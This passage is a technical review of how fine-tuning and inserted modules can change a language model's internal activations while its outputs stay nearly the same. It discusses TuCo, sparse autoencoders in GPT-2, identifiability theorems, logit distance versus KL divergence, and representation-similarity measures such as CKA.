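A nonlinear network has comparable freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons (which output zero for any negative input) to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered the hidden activations for 1,024 training images so that the activations, laid out together, resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted label stayed the same for every training image, which is a weaker condition than identical logits.

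Some changes to a ReLU network preserve its output exactly, but most of them require both the changed layer and the next layer to be trainable. For example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 changes its activation but not the network's output. Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies also preserves the output. Freezing the next layer prevents both changes because it fixes the outgoing weights. A neuron whose outgoing weights are already zero can still change without affecting the output.

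### Cancelling a change before the output

A later block in a network can also remove the drift that an earlier block added. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) gives an example with two transformer blocks and a residual stream that starts at zero. Here h is any nonzero vector.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 adds | h | 2h |
| Stream after block 1 | h | 2h |
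| Block 2 adds | h | 0 |
| Stream after block 2 | 2h | 2h |

In the original model, block 2 adds a copy of its input. In the fine-tuned model, block 1 adds an extra h and block 2 adds nothing, so the final state is the same even though the middle state has doubled.

The example needs a trainable layer downstream of the change. If block 2 had been frozen, it would have read 2h and added another 2h, and the fine-tuned model would have ended at 4h. By the formula for drift given earlier, a frozen block that computes g removes a drift d only if

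g(h + d) − g(h) = −d

so its own output has to change by exactly the opposite of the drift. A block that copies its input can't do this, but some blocks in real models may come close. Nuti and colleagues point to an observation by Elhage and colleagues that some transformer components delete information from the residual stream. If a trained layer writes in a direction that a later frozen block already erases, the drift can vanish with no training downstream.

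Nuti and colleagues designed a measure called Tuning Contribution, or TuCo, to detect such changes. At each block of the fine-tuned model, they calculate what the original block would have added to the same stream and attribute the rest to fine-tuning. They sum each part over all the blocks, at the last token of the prompt, and divide the size of the fine-tuning total by the sum of the sizes of both totals. In the example, the original blocks would have contributed h + 2h = 3h and fine-tuning contributed h − 2h = −h, so TuCo is 1/4, whereas comparing the final states gives a difference of zero.

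TuCo can also miss changes in hidden layers, because it adds the contributions before measuring their size. In a modified version of the example, the original block 2 always adds h, whatever its input. Fine-tuning again adds an extra h in block 1 but subtracts h in block 2. The middle state still doubles and the final states still match, but the fine-tuning contributions now sum to zero, so TuCo is zero.

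The paper also proves that the final states must stay close if the accumulated fine-tuning contribution stays small at every depth relative to the accumulated original contribution. Close final states do not similarly limit the changes inside. The proven limit on the distance between final states is also very loose, because it includes the factor (1 + K)ᴸ, where L is the number of blocks and K measures how sensitive the original blocks are to their inputs. With 32 blocks and K = 1, that factor is about 4.3 billion.

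In a real model, the internal and final measures can move in opposite directions. Nuti and colleagues compared Meta's language model Llama 2 7B with its fine-tuned version on prompts containing harmless questions, each answered "No", followed by a question about whether it would rain. As they added more answered questions, the two models' final states became more alike, while TuCo, the internal measure, at first increased. The model had been fully fine-tuned, so its later layers could offset changes in the earlier ones.

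### A module trained to match the outputs of frozen layers

The closest controlled test of what changes frozen layers allow in the activations they receive is *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Dan Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) inserted a sparse autoencoder halfway up GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, and trained it while keeping all of the model's own weights frozen. (Lukas Braun, who led the work on linear networks, is a different researcher.) A sparse autoencoder replaces each activation with a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The layers above it were in the same position as frozen layers above a fine-tuned one.

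Three versions of the module were trained with different objectives. The first learned to reproduce the activation it received. The second learned to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original ones, as measured by KL divergence. The third had the same objective as the second, plus a penalty for differences between the new and original activations at every later layer. All three were also penalized for using many features.

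| Training target | Increase in the model's loss (nats) | Active features per token | Length of module's output relative to the original activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the same layer | 0.145 | 69.4 | 0.92 |
| Outputs only | 0.144 | 27.5 | 0.31 |
| Outputs and later activations | 0.125 | 36.8 | 0.56 |

(The lengths leave out the first token, which has unusually large activations.)

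None of the modules matched the outputs exactly. Without a module, GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.139 nats on this text, and an increase of 0.144 nats raises its perplexity by about 15%. The module trained only on outputs and the one trained to reproduce its input raised the loss by almost exactly the same amount, so the increase cannot distinguish them. But activations at every later layer were much further from the original ones with the output-only module than with the other.

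Adding the penalty on later layers reduced those errors to about the level seen with the module trained to reproduce its input, and the loss was slightly better. The frozen layers could therefore produce similar outputs from activations close to the original ones, but training on outputs alone led to a different solution.

Part of the difference was just in the length of the activation vectors. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, a step called layer normalisation, so a vector that is too short can still have nearly the right effect. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations before comparing them, the two modules trained on outputs looked much more faithful to the original, although the overall pattern was similar. Shortening the stream can still do some harm, because the outputs that later layers add then make up a larger share of the total.

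Braun and colleagues also found a direction that, after the first token, barely affects the frozen layers' output, much like the directions that W₂ shrinks almost to nothing in the linear example. Activations before layer 10 vary most along this direction, largely because of extreme values at the first token. At all other positions, the researchers replaced each activation's component in this direction with one taken from different text. The model's output probabilities barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.01, the lowest of the 30 directions they tested. A module trained on outputs and later activations reproduced this component accurately at the first token (correlation 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262).

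Retraining the output-only module with a different random seed produced quite different features but about the same performance. The other two versions learned much more consistent features across seeds. Many sets of internal directions could therefore lead to similar outputs through the same frozen layers.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured a similar effect in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained transcoders, which are sparse replacements for feed-forward layers, and compared each feature from one run with its closest match in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output and 0.44 for those trained only on the model's final output. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures because a network may have many equally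 valid descriptions.

Their experiments also show that parts trained together can come to depend on one another's errors. They replaced all four feed-forward layers with transcoders and trained the transcoders together to match the final output. In some runs, each transcoder received the residual stream as altered by the earlier ones, while in others it received the original stream. Transcoders trained on the altered stream increased the loss by as little as 0.32 nats when tested on that stream, but by 1.6 to 2.2 nats on the original. Those trained on the original stream increased the loss by as little as 0.18 nats when tested on that stream, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 nats on the altered one. Each transcoder had learned to correct for the others as well as to perform its own layer's function. Adapters trained together at several layers could offset one another in the same way.

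An inserted module differs from a fine-tuned layer because it starts from random weights and has to compress each activation into a few features, so it begins with large errors in every direction. Training on outputs corrects the errors that affect the outputs and may leave the rest. A fine-tuned layer starts with no drift, and in the linear case plain gradient descent adds none in directions that don't affect the output. The GPT-2 experiment therefore shows how much internal change frozen layers can mask, but ordinary partial fine-tuning may produce much less.

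### Different routes through the same weights

A network can reach the same answer by different internal routes even when all its weights are frozen. Zhang and McMillan (2025) demonstrated this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* by changing the inputs to image classifiers. They worked with a common test of which pixels matter to a prediction. The test starts with a blank image, restores the pixels in order of their supposed importance, and averages the probability the classifier gives to the original answer along the way.

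Zhang and McMillan optimised the pixel order directly for this score. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, they reached 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method they tested. They then disabled the internal channels that had contributed most to the prediction on the intact image, one at a time, until the probability of the original answer had halved. The optimised order kept 82% of its score without those channels, so most of its high score came through other channels. The existing methods in the same comparison kept 38% to 46%.

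As in GPT-2, a constraint on the inner layers brought the activations closer to the original ones. Zhang and McMillan blocked any optimisation step that would push an activation further from its value on the intact image. The average cosine similarity to the original activations in the last feature block rose from 0.592 to 0.758, and the share of the score that remained without the important channels fell from 82% to 42%. The score itself dropped to 0.590. The later-layer penalty in GPT-2 caused no comparable increase in loss, though the module trained with it used more features per token than the one trained only on outputs.

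### A first layer that learns while the loss stays flat

Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, trained the first layer of a network with all the later layers frozen and found that the first layer could keep learning while the loss hardly changed. The set-up was unusual, so the result is less direct evidence of hidden change under partial fine-tuning than it sounds.

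A small "teacher" network, whose output depended on only a few directions in the input, supplied the correct answers for the synthetic training data, and a deeper "student" network learned to reproduce them. In the main freezing experiments, the student's later layers stayed at their random starting values, so there was no original model with useful abilities to preserve.

Kumar used a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser designed for weight matrices. This version, called a polar update, sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1, so the step stays the same length as the gradient shrinks, whereas ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps. Near a minimum, the weights overshoot repeatedly and the loss alternates between two values, so Kumar tracked the average of each pair of consecutive losses.

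Kumar measured learning by comparing the input directions that most affected the student's output with the directions the teacher used. The score shows how well the student recovered the teacher direction it matched worst, from 0 (missed entirely) to 1 (recovered). With four layers, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.71 while the average loss rose by about 2%. With 24 layers, it rose from 0.22 to 0.60 with a similar change in loss.

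Freezing the later layers during training could make the loss plateau, and unfreezing them could end the plateau. In one set of runs with eight layers, Kumar froze the later layers after 500 steps. Between steps 700 and 1,500, the average loss fell by 3.0%, compared with 9.7% when those layers kept training, but the alignment score rose by 0.12 in both cases. When the later layers started out frozen and began training at step 500, the previously flat loss fell by 10.8%.

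The result also depended on which later layer could train. Training the layer directly after the first was enough to end the plateau, and the loss fell by 21%. When the only trainable later layer was the one next to the output, the loss stayed nearly flat in 45 of 48 runs. Apparently, a layer close to the change could use the new features, but one near the output mostly could not.

Related experiments on students with one hidden layer suggest that a frozen output layer can keep useful features from lowering the loss. Kumar restricted the student's weights to the input directions it had learned, then refitted the output layer. In the six clearest cases, the original training loss was about 5 to 11 times the loss after this procedure. Because the restriction also changed the features, the frozen output layer may not account for the whole difference.

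The average error stayed about the same while the student's answers to individual inputs changed, so these experiments do not show a hidden layer changing while the outputs stay constant. The alignment score comes from how the student's output responds to its input, so a change in the score means that the function has changed. The plateau also depended on the optimiser, since training the first layer with gradient descent or Adam reduced the loss. In the deep students, the plateau disappeared under the approximation and the momentum settings that Kumar tested from practical versions of Muon.

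In a variation closer to partial fine-tuning, Kumar first trained all the layers of an eight-layer student for 100 or 300 steps with slow gradient descent or Adam, then froze every layer except the first. The alignment score was no higher than 0.21 when the layers were frozen, but 200 steps later it was at least 0.93 in 15 of the 16 combinations of starting point and optimiser. Gradient descent and Adam continued to lower the loss. Large polar steps usually raised it at first, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3, after which it stayed roughly steady. When faster initial training had already made the loss low, switching to large polar steps on the first layer multiplied it by between 7 and 2,000.

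## What matching outputs prove about the final layer

Outputs say little about a network's middle layers, but they tightly constrain the representation from which the model computes them. In a language model, this is the final state, z, which is the residual stream after the last block and the last normalisation. The output matrix W (the unembedding) has one row per token, and the logit of token i is the dot product of its row, wᵢ, with z. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their logits:

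log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · z

Every pair of probabilities therefore gives one linear equation for z. With enough tokens, the equations have only one solution.

### Exactly equal probabilities

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, use this fact to prove a version of a known theorem about linear identifiability. Suppose that two models have final states of the same dimension, m, and give exactly the same probabilities for every input. Then there is an invertible matrix A, the same for all inputs, such that

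z = Az′

where z and z′ are the two models' final states. The models can differ in every other respect, including their architecture and number of layers.

The theorem requires at least one of the models to meet a diversity condition. Its final states must vary across inputs in all m dimensions, and the differences between its output vectors must also span all m dimensions, which takes at least m + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 numbers in its final state. Image classifiers often fail the condition because they have too few classes. If a classifier has ten classes and 512 numbers in its final state, its outputs give at most nine independent equations, which leave at least 503 dimensions unconstrained.

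A case with three tokens and m = 2 shows how the proof works. Suppose both models give log-ratios of 3 and 1 for the first two tokens relative to the third. If subtracting the third token's output vector from the first two gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model, its state must be (3, 1). If the differences are (2, 0) and (1, 1) in the other model, its state must be (1.5, −0.5), because 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Other log-ratios would give different states, but the same matrix would convert one model's state into the other's, because the matrix depends only on the output vectors.

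If a linear probe can read a property from one model's final state, a probe with suitably converted weights can read it from the other's. Without that conversion, the original probe may fail on the other model. Distances and angles between states may also differ between the two models, because the map A can stretch the space as well as rotate it.

### When the output matrix is frozen

Partial fine-tuning often leaves the output matrix unchanged, which makes the conclusion stronger. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the logits, so two states give the same probabilities exactly when

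W(z′ − z) = c**1**

where **1** is a vector of ones and c is any number. If W has full column rank, it maps no nonzero vector to zero. With c = 0, the two states must then be identical. The invertible matrix A has become the identity, and a probe trained on the original model's final state still works without any conversion.

Different states can produce the same probabilities only if they differ along a direction that changes every logit by the same amount. For example, if the output vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), the states (3, 1) and (5, 3) give logits of 3, 1, 2 and 5, 3, 4, which produce the same probabilities. In a large language model, such a direction would have to satisfy some 50,000 equations with only a few thousand unknowns, so an exact one would be a coincidence. Engineers can check for one by subtracting the average row of the output matrix W from every row. If the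 result still has full column rank, no such direction exists, and equal probabilities mean equal states.

This argument applies separately to each input and each position in a text, so it covers only the inputs that were compared. It doesn't show that the residual stream before the last normalisation is unchanged, because doubling every value in the stream gives the same z. Layer normalisation also subtracts the stream's average, so the average can change without affecting z.

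Earlier layers can still change in the ways described in the previous section. Matching outputs from a frozen block imply matching inputs only if different inputs that the block might receive always produce different outputs, and the theorem does not guarantee this. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

### Why nearly equal is much weaker

Fine-tuned models almost never reproduce the original probabilities exactly. Whether nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equal final states depends on how one measures the difference between the probabilities. KL divergence weights tokens by their probability, so the logits of very unlikely tokens can change a great deal while barely increasing the divergence, and the final state can change with them.

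Even with a frozen output matrix, the final state can change while the output probabilities stay nearly the same. Suppose tokens A, B and C have output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and fine-tuning changes the final state for some input from (12, 3) to (12, −3). The logits change from 12, 3, −3 to 12, −3, 3. Both models give token A a probability of 0.9999, and the KL divergence is about 0.0007 nats. But the second coordinate has changed sign, so a probe that reads a property from that sign would now give the opposite answer. If the first coordinate were 20 instead of 12, the same change would produce a KL divergence of only 0.00000025 nats.

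Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that this effect has no limit when the output vectors can change too. Their construction starts with a model whose output vectors all have the same length, ρ, and point in different directions. Each input's representation is closer in angle to its own label's vector than to any other. To make the second model, they permute the output vectors among the labels, then move each input's representation so that it makes the same angle with its label's new vector as it did with the old one.

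Both models still favour the same label for every input. The probability of that label is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−ρ‖z‖gₗ))

where the sum runs over the other labels and gₗ is how much larger the cosine is for the favoured label than for label l. Every gₗ is positive, so as ρ grows, the sum shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches 1 in both models. The KL divergence between them falls to zero. The representations do not depend on ρ at all, so they remain exactly as different as they were.

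The two models' final-layer representations can also differ in a way that no linear map can correct. As inputs approach the boundary between two labels from either side, their representations in the original model can approach the same point. If one label's vector has moved and the other's has not, the two groups approach different points in the new model. A linear map from the original representations to the new ones is continuous, so it would send both groups toward the same point.

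The table shows results from a simulation using this kind of construction. Mean canonical correlation measures how closely a linear map can relate two sets of vectors, and is 1 when the fit is perfect.

| Length of output vectors, ρ | KL divergence (nats) | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
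| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The models were built by hand, so the table shows what is possible, not what fine-tuning usually does. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's representations, which would have to change a lot to reach a permuted arrangement.

### Low loss and unrelated representations

The same construction applies to training loss. If every input in the data has only one correct label, then for any loss above zero, there are two models that both achieve a lower loss but whose representations are not linearly related. Fine-tuning data for language models mostly fit this description, because a long stretch of text rarely appears twice with different next tokens. Loss can also stay low through a state change when the output matrix is frozen. In the example of tokens A, B and C, the loss is about 0.0001 nats both before and after the change if A is correct.

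Nielsen and colleagues looked for the effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. They made the final representations two-dimensional so that they could plot them. Pictures of the same category formed clusters, but the order of the clusters varied between training runs. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one model, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55.

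This pair of models is evidence only about loss, because their outputs were far from matching, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats in either direction. Their loss was not low either, since 1.19 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 0.30 for the correct label. The experiment does show that ordinarily trained networks can have nearly equal losses but quite different representations. However, both networks were trained from scratch, and two dimensions leave little room for ten clusters.

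Larger networks may differ less from one another. In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained up to 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, to classify points in a plane. As width increased, both the output distributions and the representations became more alike on average, and the degree of similarity varied less between pairs of networks.

### Logit distance

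Nearly equal outputs can guarantee similar representations only if the measure used to compare the outputs doesn't ignore unlikely tokens. The 2025 paper proposed a measure based on the variance of log-probabilities, but its guarantee is hard to use because it is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2m), which is 0.25 for a two-dimensional representation. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart.

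Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues use a simpler measure in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026). For each input, they subtract each model's average logit from all its logits, which removes any shift common to all of them. They take the Euclidean distance between the two models' resulting lists. The logit distance, d, is the root mean square of these distances over all inputs. In the example with tokens A, B and C, the logits changed by 0, −6 and 6, so the logit distance is √72, about 8.5, although the KL divergence was only 0.0007.

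A small logit distance guarantees that the final representations are close to being linearly related. The mean canonical correlation is at least

1 − d² / (mμ)

where μ is the variance of the original model's logits in the direction in which they vary least, leaving out directions in which the model's structure prevents any variation. For example, if m is 1,000, μ is 2 and d² is 100, the correlation is at least 0.95. If μ were 0.02, the formula would give −4, which guarantees nothing. A model that barely uses some dimension of its final state provides little evidence about that dimension through its logits.

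A similar result holds for concepts. If a linear probe can recover a concept's probabilities exactly from one model's final representation, the best probe on the other model has an error of at most a constant times d². The constant depends on how strongly the original output vectors respond to the directions the probe uses.

With a frozen output matrix, one can bound the movement of the state itself. Let W̄ be the output matrix after subtracting its average row, and let σ be its smallest singular value, which is the least by which it can stretch any vector of length 1. The change in the centred logits is W̄(z′ − z), so

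root-mean-square distance between states ≤ d / σ

In the three-token example, σ is about 0.82 and the bound is 10.4, while the state moved by 6. Nielsen and colleagues prove a more general bound of this form for models whose output vectors differ. Their measure of how much representations differ reduces to the root-mean-square distance when the two models share an output matrix.

### From KL divergence to logit distance

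Logit distance also controls KL divergence, which can never exceed d²/2. The reverse holds only if no probability is too close to zero. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ on every input, and τ is less than 1/3, then Nielsen and colleagues prove that

d² ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) × KL

The problem is the size of the factor. A model with 50,000 tokens can't give all of them more than 1/50,000 of the probability, so τ is at most 0.00002. Its logarithm is about −10.8, which makes the factor at least about 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats would normally count as close agreement, but the theorem still allows d² to be as large as 234,000.

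Even that overstates how useful KL is, because τ can equal 1/50,000 only if the model assigns every token the same probability. Suppose instead that the least likely token has a probability of one in 100 million. The factor rises to about 136 billion, and the limit on d² rises to about 1.4 billion. But two models with that minimum probability can't differ by more than 18.4 in any token's log-probability, so d² can't exceed about 17 million. The KL bound is therefore about 80 times weaker than this limit, which doesn't require measuring KL. In this example, KL would have to be below about 0.0001 nats to tighten the limit.

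A better proof would not improve the bound much. If the less likely of two outcomes has probability 2τ in one model and τ in the other, its log-probability differs by log 2, or 0.69, however small τ is, while the KL divergence is at most 1.4τ. Any general bound must therefore include a factor of roughly 1/τ. Averaging the KL divergences in both directions doesn't remove this factor.

A small KL divergence also doesn't show which part of a model changed. In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues built two eight-label models with identical final representations and a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats, but different output vectors. For some inputs, both models split probability evenly between labels 5 and 6, or between 7 and 8, so swapping the vectors within each pair barely changed the probabilities. This resembles training only the output matrix while every layer beneath it stays the same. The earlier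 construction also had near-zero KL, but no linear map could relate its two models' representations.

These statements all concern the worst case. Other researchers have found linearly similar representations in networks trained with cross-entropy, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else, such as the early phase of training, may cause the similarity. In partial fine-tuning, the shared starting point is an obvious candidate. Small KL may then accompany small drift quite often, but the explanation would be the starting point and the size of the updates, not the small KL.

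### Students that match the answers but lose the concepts

Nielsen and colleagues used distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a trained "teacher", to test whether the choice of measure matters in practice. They trained some students to minimise KL divergence and others to minimise a logit distance, using either squared or absolute differences. They used five teachers and trained five students per teacher with each method.

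The clearest results come from SUB, a set of synthetic pictures of birds from 33 species. Each picture is also labelled with one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour. The teacher learned a ten-dimensional representation in which both the species and the attribute are linearly readable. The students learned from the teacher's species outputs. Nielsen and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to read the attributes from the students' representations.

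| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The students trained on KL identified species slightly better than the teacher, but a linear classifier could recover almost no information about attributes from them (guessing an attribute would succeed 3% of the time). The other students kept most of this information. Their correlation with the teacher was 0.99, but attribute recovery was still 17 to 20 percentage points worse than from the teacher, so specific information can be lost even when average similarity is high.

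Species accuracy would not have revealed the lost concept. KL divergence from the teacher might have, because it was lower in the students trained on logits than in those trained to minimise it. The experiment therefore compares two training objectives and doesn't isolate the effect of representations at equal KL. It is strong evidence that a student can lose a concept and still have good accuracy, and weaker evidence that it can do so with a very small KL.

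The other datasets showed a similar pattern. On synthetic points with seven labels, all the students matched the teacher's accuracy of 0.999, but the mean canonical correlation was 0.58 after training on KL and 0.999 after training on logits. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image categories, the correlation was 0.52 after training on KL and about 0.77 after training on logits. The students there differed in size from the teacher and were less accurate, scoring 48% to 49% compared with the teacher's 54%.

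A fine-tuned model usually starts with the concepts that a student has to learn, so it would probably retain more of them than these students acquired at the same level of agreement. To preserve the final representation, engineers could still add a penalty on logit distance to the fine-tuning loss, on inputs where the behaviour should stay the same. This would also preserve any noise in the original logits for unlikely tokens, a drawback that Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge. They ran no experiments on language models, where unlikely tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary.

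### Tasks with more answers constrain more

The number of possible answers limits how much any output measure can reveal about the final layer. A yes-or-no classifier has only one log-ratio per input, so even identical probabilities fix only one dimension of the final state. With 20 classes, they can fix up to 19 dimensions.

Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations contain the same information about the answer to a detailed task, they also contain the same information about any coarser answer that can be derived from it. For example, two representations that are equivalent for naming an animal's species are also equivalent for saying whether it is a bird or a fish, but the reverse doesn't follow. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the input, so the one-way relation described earlier, from similar representations to functional similarity, is a special case of this result.

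The result also holds for usable information, provided the predictors can convert a detailed answer into the coarser one. Usable information counts only what a limited set of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract, so whether two representations are equivalent depends on the predictors. In comparisons across image classifiers, allowing any linear map with a shift always made representations look at least as similar as allowing only rotations did.

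Almudévar and Ortega compared networks trained on CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories fall into 20 broader groups. They passed one network's representation through a small trained converter into another network's final layers and measured how much accuracy remained. They used the same networks to classify images into the 100 categories and into the 20 groups. By this measure, pairs of networks were more similar on the groups than on the categories, with a few exceptions among pairs that were already very similar. Some of the differences between the representations therefore concerned details that the broader task didn't need.

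The experiments covered only image classifiers, none of them transformers, but the practical implication for fine-tuning is fairly clear. Even perfect agreement on a four-option multiple-choice test is weak evidence about the final layer. Comparing full next-token distributions on varied text is a much more demanding test, provided the measure gives enough weight to unlikely tokens.

### What each output measure can certify

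The table assumes that the output matrix is frozen and still has full column rank when its average row is subtracted from each row. Each entry describes only the final state after the last normalisation, on the inputs compared.

| Measure | If the match is perfect | If the match is close |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Equal losses don't determine the state | A low loss shows only that the correct token is usually far ahead |
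| Top-choice agreement | The same token leads, but the state's length and much of its direction are free | The same token leads on most inputs |
| KL divergence | The state is identical | Likely tokens kept similar probabilities, but the state may have moved far |
| Logit distance | The state is identical | The state moved by at most d/σ on average |

If fine-tuning also trained the output matrix, matching outputs prove that the final-layer representations are identical only up to a single invertible linear map, given the diversity condition. The limit d/σ no longer applies, but the bound on canonical correlation still does.

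None of these bounds apply to the layers before the final state, which can change a great deal even when the logit distance is zero. Anyone who has both models' weights can compare their final states directly, since the models compute them before the logits. The bounds are therefore most useful to people who can see only a model's outputs, provided those outputs include the logits or probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

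## Measuring drift by the geometry of activations

Anyone who has the weights of both models can measure drift in the middle layers as directly as in the final state. They can run both models on the same inputs, compare the activations at each layer, and plot the result against depth.

For the depth profiles described earlier, Billa averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens in a text, so each of the 290 texts gave one vector per layer. Averaging keeps the tables small, but opposite changes at two tokens cancel out. Recording only the last token avoids that problem but ignores every other position. Both models also have to read identical tokens. If only the fine-tuned model gets its prompts in a chat template, the effect of the template will look like drift.

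### Five measures

For one input, let a be a layer's activation in the original model and b the same layer's activation in the fine-tuned model. Two measures compare these vectors as they stand:

cosine similarity = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

relative distance = ‖b − a‖ / ‖a‖

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Relative distance is the length of the drift divided by the length of the original activation. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) computes both measures, the first as cosine distance, at each of a model's 36 layers and averages them over 1,992 inputs.

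The other three measures compare all the inputs at once. Let X and Y be the two models' tables of activations at a layer, after subtracting each neuron's average.

For Procrustes distance, one scales each table so that its squared entries add up to 1, then rotates or reflects one table to bring it as close as possible to the other. The remaining distance is

√(2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗)

where ‖XᵀY‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The distance is 0 if a rotation makes the tables identical, and √2, or about 1.41, if no neuron in one model correlates with any neuron in the other. (Some researchers skip the scaling.)

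Mean canonical correlation is the average correlation between pairs of weighted sums of neurons, with one sum in each pair from each model. The first pair is the one whose sums correlate most strongly across the inputs. Each later pair is the most strongly correlated pair whose sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

Linear CKA compares the dot products between inputs. XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs' activations in the original model, and YYᵀ contains the same for the fine-tuned model. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, each treated as one long vector. It equals

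‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The measures ignore different changes to the fine-tuned model's activations. The table's entries for the last three measures follow the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, adjusted for the scaling and centring used here.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Same shift for every input | Other invertible linear maps |
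|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Registers | Ignores | Registers | Registers |
| Relative distance | Registers | Registers | Registers | Registers |
| Procrustes distance | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Registers |
| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Registers |
| Mean canonical correlation | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

### High scores that hide large changes

A cosine similarity of 0.96 sounds close to identical. But for two vectors of equal length, the squared relative distance is then 2 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08, so the difference between them is 28% as long as the activation itself. That is enough for a direction carrying 2% of the activation's squared length to reverse its sign completely. (The next section looks at which features move in this way.)

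Cosine similarity can also be high because the activations for all inputs share a large component. Suppose every activation contains the same component of length 5, plus an input-specific component of length 1. If fine-tuning replaces every input-specific component with an unrelated one, the cosine is still about 25/26, or 0.96. Subtracting the average activation first removes the shared component and lowers the cosine to about 0. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which compares models trained on clean and noisy data, uses a centred cosine of this kind.

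CKA is insensitive to changes in weak directions. Suppose a layer's activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, one with variance 100, and fine-tuning replaces the other with an unrelated signal that has the same variance as the direction it replaces. The weaker the replaced direction was, the less the CKA score falls.

| Variance of the replaced direction | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance (0 to 1.41) | Mean canonical correlation |
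|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the layer has lost one of its two signals, but CKA has fallen by only 0.0001. The formula squares the variances, so a direction with a hundredth of another's variance has a ten-thousandth of its weight. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that CKA depends on the square of a perturbed direction's variance, while a score closely related to Procrustes distance depends on the variance itself.

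Mean canonical correlation is 0.5 in every row because it counts all directions equally. This makes it good at detecting the loss of a weak signal, but directions that contain only noise count just as much. The measure also requires more inputs than neurons. BERT-base has 768 neurons per layer, so with only 290 inputs, weighted sums of its neurons can reproduce almost any pattern across the inputs. The correlations would then be 1 between almost any two models.

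Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness of CKA in BERT-base. They deleted principal components (directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them) from the last layer's activations, starting with the lowest-variance ones, and trained a linear probe to predict a sentence's sentiment from what remained. They counted a deletion as detectable once it produced a larger distance than the one between two BERTs pretrained from different random seeds.

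| Measure | Share of components deleted when the change became detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | About 55% | 75% |

Probe accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%, so CKA failed to detect the loss of more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Projection-weighted canonical correlation, which gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the activations, was instead too sensitive to the random seed. By that measure, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of a BERT with a different seed than from any other layer of its own network.

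### When a rotation is a real change

Ignoring rotations makes sense for separately trained models, whose neurons have no common order or orientation. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) finds that such models can have similar geometry, as measured by CKA, but extremely low cosine similarity. Rotating one model's activations onto the other's brings their coordinates closer together.

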